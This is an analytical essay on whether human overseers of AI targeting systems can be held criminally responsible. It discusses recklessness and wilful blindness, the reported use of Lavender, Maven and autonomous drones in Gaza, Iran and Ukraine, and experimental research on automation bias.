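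The total is more relevant to the crime of causing excessive civilian harm, because the Rome Statute compares that harm with the *overall* military advantage. A prosecutor could argue that an officer who plans 120 strikes knows roughly how many civilians the strikes will kill. However, the crime concerns "incidental" harm, which usually means harm to people near a target, not to someone wrongly chosen as the target. The prosecutor would also have to show that the deaths were clearly excessive compared with the value of about 114 correct strikes.

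Recklessness largely avoids the conflict between judging the whole shift and judging a single strike. The officer knows about the risk either way, and a court can ask whether she was justified in taking it. Suppose that watching two minutes of video for each of the 120 nominations would reveal four of the six expected mistakes. This would take four hours of a twelve-hour shift. An officer who had the time and skipped the check would find it hard to justify each approval, even though each was probably correct. If no useful check was possible, her justification would depend on how much the strikes mattered and whether there was a safer way to achieve the same thing.

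Negligence could cover risks that the officer did not notice. For example, she might have missed that five of the last six mistakes involved houses with a workshop attached. A negligence charge would help a prosecutor mainly in a national court that punishes negligence.

### Avoiding knowledge and being unable to get it

American law has two well-known rules for people who avoid learning inconvenient facts. One is in the Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that many states have drawn on. It treats a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a "high probability" that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. The rule applies even if he did nothing to avoid finding out.

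The US Supreme Court adopted a stricter rule in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court borrowed the doctrine of wilful blindness from criminal law, requiring that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Someone who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, not wilfully blind.

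Neither rule would usually apply to the officer. A 5% chance is not a high probability, and under the Model Penal Code her honest belief that the target is a fighter would keep the rule from applying even if it were. The 99.8% figure does not help the prosecutor much, because it is the probability that at least one of the 120 targets is a civilian, while the charge concerns this house.

An alert could change that. Suppose the officer gets a type of alert that is right half the time, and switches off the video because she does not want to see who is in the house. She has deliberately avoided the truth, and the remaining dispute is whether a 50% chance is a high probability, since neither rule gives a number. If she never opened the video because she had other decisions waiting, she did not deliberately avoid the truth, though she may still have been reckless.

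An overseer who cannot understand a system is in a different position from one who prefers not to. If no expert can interpret an agent's log, an overseer who leaves it unread is not avoiding knowledge. If a course would have taught her to read it, declining the course looks more like avoidance, but only if she declined because she suspected what she would find, rather than because she was busy, for example.

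She can be wilfully blind to other facts even if the agent is opaque to everyone. For example, the army might send her footage after each strike, and she might ask to stop receiving it after two videos show dead children. Watching more would not have helped her understand the agent's reasoning, but she would have learned whom it was killing. Her request might still fall short of wilful blindness, because two videos may not make her believe that the next target is probably a civilian. But it would be strong evidence that she was conscious of a risk.

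It is less clear how the ICC would treat such a person. The Rome Statute requires awareness and does not mention wilful blindness. Judges can infer from the circumstances that she knew, but that is different from treating her as though she knew.

### When approving without understanding is reckless

Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Not understanding a system does not by itself make someone reckless. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown what the drugs do. The officer needs to know how often the agent is wrong in conditions like hers, and what she can do to catch its mistakes.

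Lawyers disagree about how much technical knowledge the law of war requires. Bo and colleagues report that some writers want users to have heightened knowledge of how a complex weapon functions, while experts they consulted thought users need only know its effects in a particular attack. They add that users may assume that the people who built and tested a weapon acted in good faith. This seems fair to an officer, since no army could operate if each soldier had to repeat the engineers' work, but it protects her only while she has no reason to doubt them.

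Instructions can also show where acceptable reliance ends. Legal reviews of new weapons can lead to manuals that say when and where to use them. Bo and colleagues argue that using a weapon outside those circumstances can be evidence of intent or knowledge. Recklessness would often describe the officer's case better. If the manual says the agent has been tested only in open country, and she uses it in a city, she no longer knows the error rate, which might still be 5% or might be 30%. She cannot defend herself by saying she did not know how large the risk was, because she knew nobody had measured it.

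But recklessness requires some awareness of risk, and a person who understands less may be aware of fewer risks. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) describes a weapon that was programmed to attack a tank but attacks a bus full of civilians, and an operator who does not stop it. The article asks whether it matters if he did not perceive the danger, or foresaw it and decided to proceed. This matters for recklessness because only an operator who foresaw the danger can be reckless. A skilled overseer who recognises a warning sign and ignores it may therefore be guilty, while a colleague who cannot interpret the same sign is not.

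The prosecutor can partly answer this by pointing to a more general awareness, since an overseer who knows she would not recognise a dangerous nomination knows something important about the risk of approving one. If she approves anyway, a court could ask why she thought that was safe. She would have a good answer if the system had passed its tests in the same kind of terrain. It would not be a good answer that everyone else was approving nominations, although that may reduce her sentence if her superiors set the pace and would have punished her for slowing down.

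### Heller and Bo on whether the gap is new

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, thinks that critics exaggerate the accountability gap. In *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argued that war already involves many deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible. A soldier commits no war crime if he attacks a civilian vehicle that he believes is an enemy tank, or if he fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and he did not suspect that it might. Heller therefore argued that an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons should worry us only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers".

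Heller expects autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people do, because bias, fear and anger affect human judgment. If he is right, rejecting the weapons to preserve accountability could mean accepting more civilian deaths so that there is sometimes a person to punish.

In a 2025 reply, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo accepts that the accountability gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. One objection is that present evidence does not allow a comparison between humans and autonomous weapons. States have not agreed on how many errors are tolerable, and there are no good statistics on how often human targeting goes wrong. A system's accuracy is also measured on a sample of data and may not carry over to a new battlefield.

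Bo also doubts that human errors and machine errors can be separated. People choose the training data, label it and decide what counts as suspicious behaviour, and the resulting software shapes what other people decide. Some human errors are "forced" because earlier faults in the system made them unavoidable. Suppose the officer approves the wrong house because the agent misread a photograph, the engineers chose poor training images and her commander gave her six minutes to decide. It makes little sense to ask whether that mistake was human or artificial.

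The strongest part of Bo's reply concerns the word "mistake". Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The analyst thinks the commander forced an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander believes the information was good. Bo fears that AI will add more layers to this process. Calling the result an accident can then hide decisions that people could have made differently.

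Heller's argument is right about a single honest mistake, and it would be unfair to convict the officer of something the law would excuse in a rifleman. But his comparison depends on whether one counts the error rate or the number of errors. Suppose human analysts prepare 30 targets in a shift and get 10% of them wrong, which makes three mistakes. If the agent gets only 5% wrong but produces 120 targets, it makes six. It kills more civilians by mistake despite its lower error rate, and the number of deaths for which nobody is held responsible may well rise.

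Heller responded to Bo and other critics in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the last article in the exchange. No court has tested either position. As of Bo's reply, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI-enabled targeting system. Bo expects future cases to focus less on people who wanted to kill civilians and more on people who failed to supervise, and on whether those supervisors could foresee and understand the risks. That would make the overseer's understanding a central issue at trial. Bo also warns that courts might blame operators for taking known risks when control was spread among many people.

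### Digital co-perpetrators and accountable buyers

Scharf and Bazzy propose treating an AI system as a "digital co-perpetrator" so that more people can be held responsible for its unlawful results. The machine would not be a defendant, but the humans who knowingly contributed to those results, including commanders, programmers and procurement officers, would be accessories. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability.

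Scharf and Bazzy take the ICC's 2014 judgment against Katanga as their model, comparing him to people who deploy targeting software with known or reasonably foreseeable dangers. The judges did not convict Katanga as a principal for an attack on the village of Bogoro, but they found that he had contributed significantly to the crimes, including by helping to supply weapons. They applied Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, which covers people who contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose.

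They also think this approach would remove the incentive to stay ignorant. Developers and operators have less to gain by leaving a system's details unexamined if guilt depends on knowingly contributing to a dangerous system rather than on understanding how it works. This is the best argument for their proposal, and it supports a recklessness standard equally well.

But the Katanga case is a poor precedent for it. Under Article 25(3)(d), a contributor must at least know that the group intends to commit the crime. The attackers at Bogoro intended to kill civilians, and the judges found that Katanga knew this. The people around the officer's agent intend to strike fighters, and the agent's errors do not give them a criminal purpose. Scharf and Bazzy suggest extending liability to people who "should have known" that their contributions bypassed safeguards, which is even further from what the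 article requires.

Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, would put more responsibility on the people who acquire and review the technology. They argue that commanders will be unable to meet the "should have known" standard when AI-enabled systems carry out many tasks in the same operation. They would ask whether the commander behaved reasonably, and would require armies to teach when, where and at what level of risk each system may be used. This training would have to be widespread enough for commanders to judge whether a peer had acted reasonably.

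Under a proposal called "acquisition accountability", the officials who approved a system, rather than the commander, would be criminally liable for its later violations if these were objectively foreseeable. The officer would probably welcome this, since she did not choose the agent. But a known 5% error rate makes some mistakes foreseeable for the official who approved the agent, the commander who deployed it and the officer who used it. It would be wrong to automatically excuse a commander or officer who could have prevented a mistake by using the system more carefully. Unless the law changed, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the official had the intent or knowledge that the Rome Statute requires.

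The emphasis on training is more immediately useful. An officer and her judges may now have no shared idea of what counts as competent supervision of an agent. If armies taught every officer to watch the video before approving a strike on a house, a court could say with some confidence that skipping it was a gross departure from normal conduct.

### Suppliers as accomplices

The company that built the agent may understand it better than anyone in the army. In October 2026, the ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* considered whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute. The ICC can try only human beings, so any defendants would have to be executives, engineers or other staff.

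Article 25(3)(c) covers accomplices who assist a crime, including by "providing the means for its commission". Hassan and Osman, in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility*, conclude that people who facilitate crimes by AI-based weapons are highly likely to be responsible under this provision. That seems too optimistic, because the article also requires the accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a supplier's usual purpose is to make money. Lawyers disagree about how strictly to read the purpose requirement, but on a strict reading, an executive's knowledge of what the customer was doing would not be enough.

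Other courts have convicted suppliers who knew how their products were being used. In 1946, a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death for supplying Zyklon B to concentration camps, after the prosecution argued that he knew the SS was using it to kill people. An executive would be in a comparable position if she kept a targeting system running for an army that she knew was using it to attack civilians on purpose, but not if she sold a system that sometimes made mistakes.

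AI suppliers also tend to stay involved longer than traditional arms manufacturers. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) explains that many products will need constant monitoring and updates during use, and that armies without enough technical knowledge will rely on their suppliers for advice. This weakens the programmers' defence that they did their work before any conflict began, because an engineer who adjusts the agent every night during a campaign could hardly claim that.

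That engineer may also see error reports that the officer never receives. Suppose he discovers that his latest update has raised the error rate for houses to 25%, and his manager tells him to keep quiet. The officer goes on approving houses, believing the rate is still 5%. The engineer and his manager are more to blame than she is. But if her honest mistake means that she committed no war crime, there may be no crime for them to have assisted. The prosecutor could argue that they committed a war crime through her, but three out of four houses would still be correct targets, so he would struggle to prove that they were virtually certain she would strike the family. He would have a much better chance of convicting them in a national court that accepts recklessness.

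## AI targeting in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine, 2023 to 2026

The legal arguments have mostly concerned hypothetical overseers, but journalists have described real ones in three wars, usually relying on anonymous sources. Some of these overseers approved targets without knowing why they had been chosen. But in the best documented case, an American strike on a school in Iran, the main failures seem to have been old data and ignored warnings, which people could have corrected without understanding any AI system's reasoning.

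### Lavender, the Gospel and the twenty-second check

The Israeli military has used several AI systems in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures to bomb, dozens in a day according to Common Dreams. Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Conversation describes a third system, Where's Daddy?, which tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families.

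Much of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an investigation that two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published in April 2024. The outlets relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who, as Progressive Hub notes, had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. The Guardian reported that Lavender had identified 37,000 potential targets, a figure Nover repeats in *Israel's lethal AI*.

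According to the investigation's account in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's target lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that he was male. By the same account, the army allowed this although people knew that Lavender made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

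The Israeli military says the output is only advisory and people still make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover adds that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a recommendation has still made the decision. The dispute is over how much judgment he exercised. Interviews with six anonymous officers cannot show how typical such short reviews were or how many people died because of a mistake. If the error rate held for all 37,000 targets, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, but the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

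The check that the source described was nearly useless against the errors he knew about. Confirming that a target is male would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man who merely knew someone in Hamas.

These reviewers did not know why Lavender had chosen a target, but they might have been able to find out. The raw intelligence existed, and the army did not require them to look at it. A reviewer who spent an hour on it might have seen that the case against a man was weak, even if nobody could have explained how Lavender had combined the data. So at least part of their ignorance resulted from a policy, and the people who set that policy are better candidates for blame than the officers who followed it.

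Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target verifies nothing, however much time she has, because she cannot inspect the premises behind its selection. The law of war assumes that an attacker can state the facts that made her believe a target was lawful, but a probability score does not give her those facts.

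This argument leaves out the option of checking the target instead, for instance by watching video of a building that the Gospel has proposed. But video does not show whether a man belongs to an armed group, which a system like Lavender infers from patterns in data. To check that inference, the officer needs independent intelligence about the man. The essay's argument is therefore much stronger for systems that mark people than for systems that mark buildings.

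One of the most serious allegations about Gaza is that officers had permission to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative whom Lavender flagged, according to a +972 report repeated by Responsible Statecraft. If that is true, a person chose the number and knew what it meant. A prosecutor trying to prove that attacks caused excessive civilian harm could start with that person and would not need to explain how Lavender worked. Bo noted that nobody had brought such a case by 2025.

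### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the US company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

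Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. Staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). It can also suggest targets and help rank ways to hit them, taking account of fuel and munitions.

A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this average doesn't measure the attention each target got, because many teams work at once and much of the work may be years old. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialists designate buildings as targets years in advance, with layers of oversight. An entry may then go unreviewed until someone considers a strike. A platform that speeds up this last stage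 therefore leaves less time to notice that an old entry has become wrong.

Maven also drew on Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Hours earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude because of a dispute with Anthropic. The New York Times (2026) describes a more limited role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti says Claude scans and summarises documents. These accounts could all be true, but none establishes what Claude contributed to any particular strike.

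### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died. Other counts differ, but all the main accounts agree that most of the dead were children.

The US military's preliminary inquiry found that the United States was responsible, according to people who described the findings to The New York Times. Public evidence supports this finding. A verified video shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. Trump at first blamed Iran. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by July Trump accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

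The school building had once been part of the base, which belonged to the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A fence built between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field, and walls painted blue and pink. Air Force Times notes that the school had its own website, and Albergotti adds that it appeared in Iranian business listings.

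At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and used a digital tool to flag them in 2019. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the tool had no link to the official target database and that the information never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency then passed the entry to Central Command with the building labeled a military target, and officers there used the outdated data to create the missile's coordinates.

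Senator Tim Kaine describes the analyst's part differently. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he writes that the concerns "were not heeded" and asks what formal procedures exist for raising such concerns and for reviewing a target afterwards (Kaine, 2026). The difference matters legally because anyone who read the note and dismissed it had a specific warning that the target might be a school. If the note stayed in a tool that the target developers could not see, it was not available to them, and under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test it would give them no reason to know.

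Cohen's sources say that senior commanders did get warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. The commanders reportedly bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and approved strikes including the one that hit the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

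If this is right, the software displayed a correct "out of date" warning and people overrode it. An overseer could understand that warning without understanding a neural network.

### How much of Minab was about AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but that the cause was probably a common human error. Albergotti's sources also blamed people. They thought AI would probably not have made this mistake, since comparing old and new satellite images, or searching the internet, could have revealed the school. Reviewers normally recheck targets in the day or two before a strike, and can ask for computer vision software to compare images if something seems odd. It is not publicly known whether they did so before the Minab strike.

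By September the account had changed somewhat. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly named three contributing causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. The headline goes further than the reported findings. Relying on a platform can mean trusting an AI recommendation or assuming that someone else has already checked whatever appears on the screen.

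People made that second mistake long before Maven existed. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had supplied incorrect data based on old maps. According to The New York Times, military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Both replies are consistent with the published facts, but neither addresses the effect of speed. According to former officials cited by O'Connor, the AI-supported systems largely did what they were programmed to do, but the people using them may have been unable to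 keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that armies deploy such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Generating so many targets can leave too little time to check a ten-year-old entry, even if the system works correctly.

Officers' inability to understand the AI may still prove to have played some part. An officer could have been misled without being able to detect it if Maven ranked the school highly and nobody could tell why, or if a summary by Claude left out the age of the data. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target. Maven's records might settle that question, which anonymous briefings cannot do.

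### What the commanders could be accused of

The reported warnings do not show that the commanders knew they were attacking a school. An alert about old data means that an entry may be wrong, and most old entries for a naval base probably still describe one. If the commanders believed they were attacking a naval base, a prosecutor could not easily prove the Rome Statute crime of intentionally attacking civilians. The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, so an American court or disciplinary body is more likely to judge them.

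Recklessness would be easier to argue because, on Cohen's account, the commanders knew they were relying on old intelligence and went ahead to save time. Saving time is a weak justification for not checking a building that had been on a target list for years, although the commanders might reply that the sailors in the base could have scattered once the war began. They would have a better reply if nearly every Iranian target carried the same alert. Even then, they could have started by checking the targets that were near homes or had changed hands, or postponed those strikes.

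The press accounts do not identify the commander who approved this strike or show which alerts he saw. They describe "senior commanders" and a practice that covered many targets. A criminal court would need to know what the defendant had been told about the specific building.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. Michigan Public (2026) reported that it would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to the people who carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and, according to members of Congress, submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command then kept the report. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

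It had not ended by July. A US official told Cohen that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved many layers of possible mistakes. Cohen's other sources were more suspicious and said that Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, although the information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar errors.

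The military had also not ordered a standard review in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the available intelligence about a strike. The official said the independent investigation replaced this review, but one of Cohen's sources said the military could have done both at once. The agency had angered the White House a year earlier by finding that American strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities, and its director later lost his job. Its analysts could not have decided who was at fault for Minab, but an investigator could have used their findings as evidence.

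In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the document until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

It also had not publicly announced any charges or disciplinary action over the strike. It may have disciplined someone in private, but the families and the public would have no way of knowing, the problem Malik and colleagues had warned of. Hegseth faced efforts in Congress to impeach him. *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (Stewart, 2026) describes a video in which he promised to fight those efforts. Impeachment can remove an official from office, but it cannot convict him or anyone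 below him of a crime.

At a congressional hearing on 16 September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, Oliverio reported. That is a fair concern on a day with 1,000 strikes. But people had about ten years before the war to authenticate the target at Minab, and one analyst had apparently done so. Slowing down the last two days would have helped only if somebody had used the time to check a recent picture.

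### Drones without a link to their operators

In Ukraine, an overseer may receive no information between launch and impact because jamming cuts the link to the drone. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two incidents in which drones flew without human control and killed people.

In the earlier attack, in 2024, a swarm of ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks this was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed anyone. The claim that AI chose the targets comes from a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said "everything will be dead" in the area selected for an attack. A manufacturer has an interest in making such a weapon sound effective, so the claim needs better evidence than his word.

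Even if it is true, killing enemy combatants is normally lawful, so no one needs to answer for their deaths as a crime. The danger is that "everything" could include civilians or surrendering soldiers. If the drones attack whoever is in the area, the person who selects the area has to know that no such people are there. He can learn that from reconnaissance but not from an explanation of the drones' software.

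The second incident killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. A Russian drone guided by experimental AI had been programmed to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Forensic analysis showed that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

The drone's operators chose fuel tanks as the target, and the drone seems to have hit something on the way. The reported facts therefore do not support the description, sometimes given, of a machine choosing to kill civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, since the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". Probably nobody did. But if the petrol station had no military use and the operators knew it, they deliberately attacked a civilian object, and the law can punish that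 whether the drone arrived or crashed.

If the station was a lawful target, the case depends on what the people who launched the drone knew about it. Someone who sends a drone with experimental software to fly itself through a built-up area knows, or could easily find out, whether anyone has tested how well it avoids buildings. Launching it without such tests could be reckless. Recklessness might be enough for a national court, but probably not for the ICC.

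Investigators can sometimes learn something from a drone that flew without a link, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore goes too far in arguing that it is impossible to verify, even afterwards, what such a drone saw or targeted. Investigators would learn much more from a drone that stored its images and survived the explosion, which most attack drones will not do. The law could require an army to keep a copy of the software and its test results at home, so that the drone's explosion would not destroy them.

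Like Yamashita, the operators in Zaporizhzhia had no information about what was happening, but they had launched a weapon built to work without contact. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports no prosecution over either incident and thinks prosecution is unlikely when a system kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it.

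## What human overseers can notice and understand: experiments, 2024 to 2026

Press reports from Gaza and Iran describe people who approved targets with little checking, but the reports cannot show whether more careful people would have caught the mistakes. Researchers can test this in experiments, at least for simpler tasks, by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. Relying on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies is called automation bias. If even careful professionals often do this, it is harder to say that a reasonable overseer would have noticed a particular error.

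### Recognising aircraft with an AI's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of their wings and tails. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

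When the suggestion came from the AI, people who knew least about AI switched 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Because the suggestion was often right, these figures measure how readily people defer to AI rather than how often it misleads them. Switching also varied with skill at the task. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

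In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the civilians switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

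The cadets' training may explain the gap, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%, and more of them were studying technical subjects. They also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. Encouragingly, the cadets switched almost twice as often when told the aid had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians. If future officers respond sensibly to information about testing, an army that withholds test results from them has a weaker case for blaming them.

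Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust of AI, because it appears from the totals to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. Too much distrust can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the onboard computer system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

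The officer in the invented case receives six wrong nominations per shift. If she followed wrong advice as rarely as the cadets did, she would approve about one of them every two shifts. At the civilians' rate, she would approve about one per shift. But the cadets could see the wings they had to judge, while the officer may have nothing on her screen that distinguishes a fighter from his neighbour. The cadets also judged only ten aircraft, in about twelve minutes, and nobody died if they were wrong. The officer might be more careful than a cadet because she fears killing a child, but she might also be less careful by the eleventh hour of her shift.

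The experiment also could not measure errors in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. This is the error to expect from an overseer who lets an agent run and intervenes only when something looks wrong.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors are more like the officer than students are, because they answer professionally for decisions they make with software. Some of them did much worse than the cadets. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very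 experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

An officer who did no better than the very experienced radiologists would approve about three of her six wrong nominations, and one who performed like the inexperienced group would approve about five. The estimates range from one wrong approval every two shifts to five in a single shift, so a court cannot use these studies to determine how many errors a reasonable overseer would catch. An expert witness would have to test comparable officers on the same agent and the same kind of target.

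Even then, the result would not settle whether the officer was negligent, because a court can find a common practice careless. It would have more weight on a charge of recklessness, because a mistake that very experienced specialists make more than half the time is hard to call a gross departure from normal conduct.

A more accurate agent may also make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer whose agent is right 95% of the time sees 19 correct results for each wrong one. A prosecutor who argues that the officer should have been suspicious has to explain what would have made her so on this occasion.

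*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. In a trial of AI-assisted pathology, pathologists' accuracy fell after AI advice in only 32 observations, or 0.6%. But that is a percentage of all observations, including those in which the AI was right, so it does not show how well the pathologists resisted wrong advice.

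In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect AI recommendations less than correct ones on average, yet accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts these results with those of a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI and followed it more when it was right.

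That combination could matter in a criminal case, because a person who doubts bad advice and follows it anyway has noticed a risk, the first step towards recklessness, while complete trust in the advice may be negligence. The study reports averages, so it does not prove that the same people doubted a recommendation and accepted it. A prosecutor would still have to show that the officer herself had doubts, perhaps from a message she sent or from how long she hesitated.

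### Training, explanations and time

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, AI errors worsened diagnostic reasoning even among physicians trained to use AI. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

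*From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

In another experiment, supporting evidence seems to have made wrong advice more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians with and without help from a language model. The help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model cited a source that supported its answer, physicians resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% without such a citation. They also accepted correct advice more often with a supporting citation, 77% of the time compared with 34%. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer,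 so some may have rated a source favourably because the answer had already convinced them.

An army that adds explanations to its targeting software therefore cannot assume that its officers will catch more errors. The explanations may only make them more confident in every nomination, good or bad. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs make people check the output independently. An officer might, for example, watch the video before reading what the agent has written about the house.

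*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* supports this with a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation were less easily misled. But in the aircraft experiments everyone also answered before seeing the advice, and some people still abandoned a correct answer. Judging first also helps only if the overseer has evidence to base a judgment on. An officer with no evidence of her own about whether a man belongs to an armed group would just be guessing.

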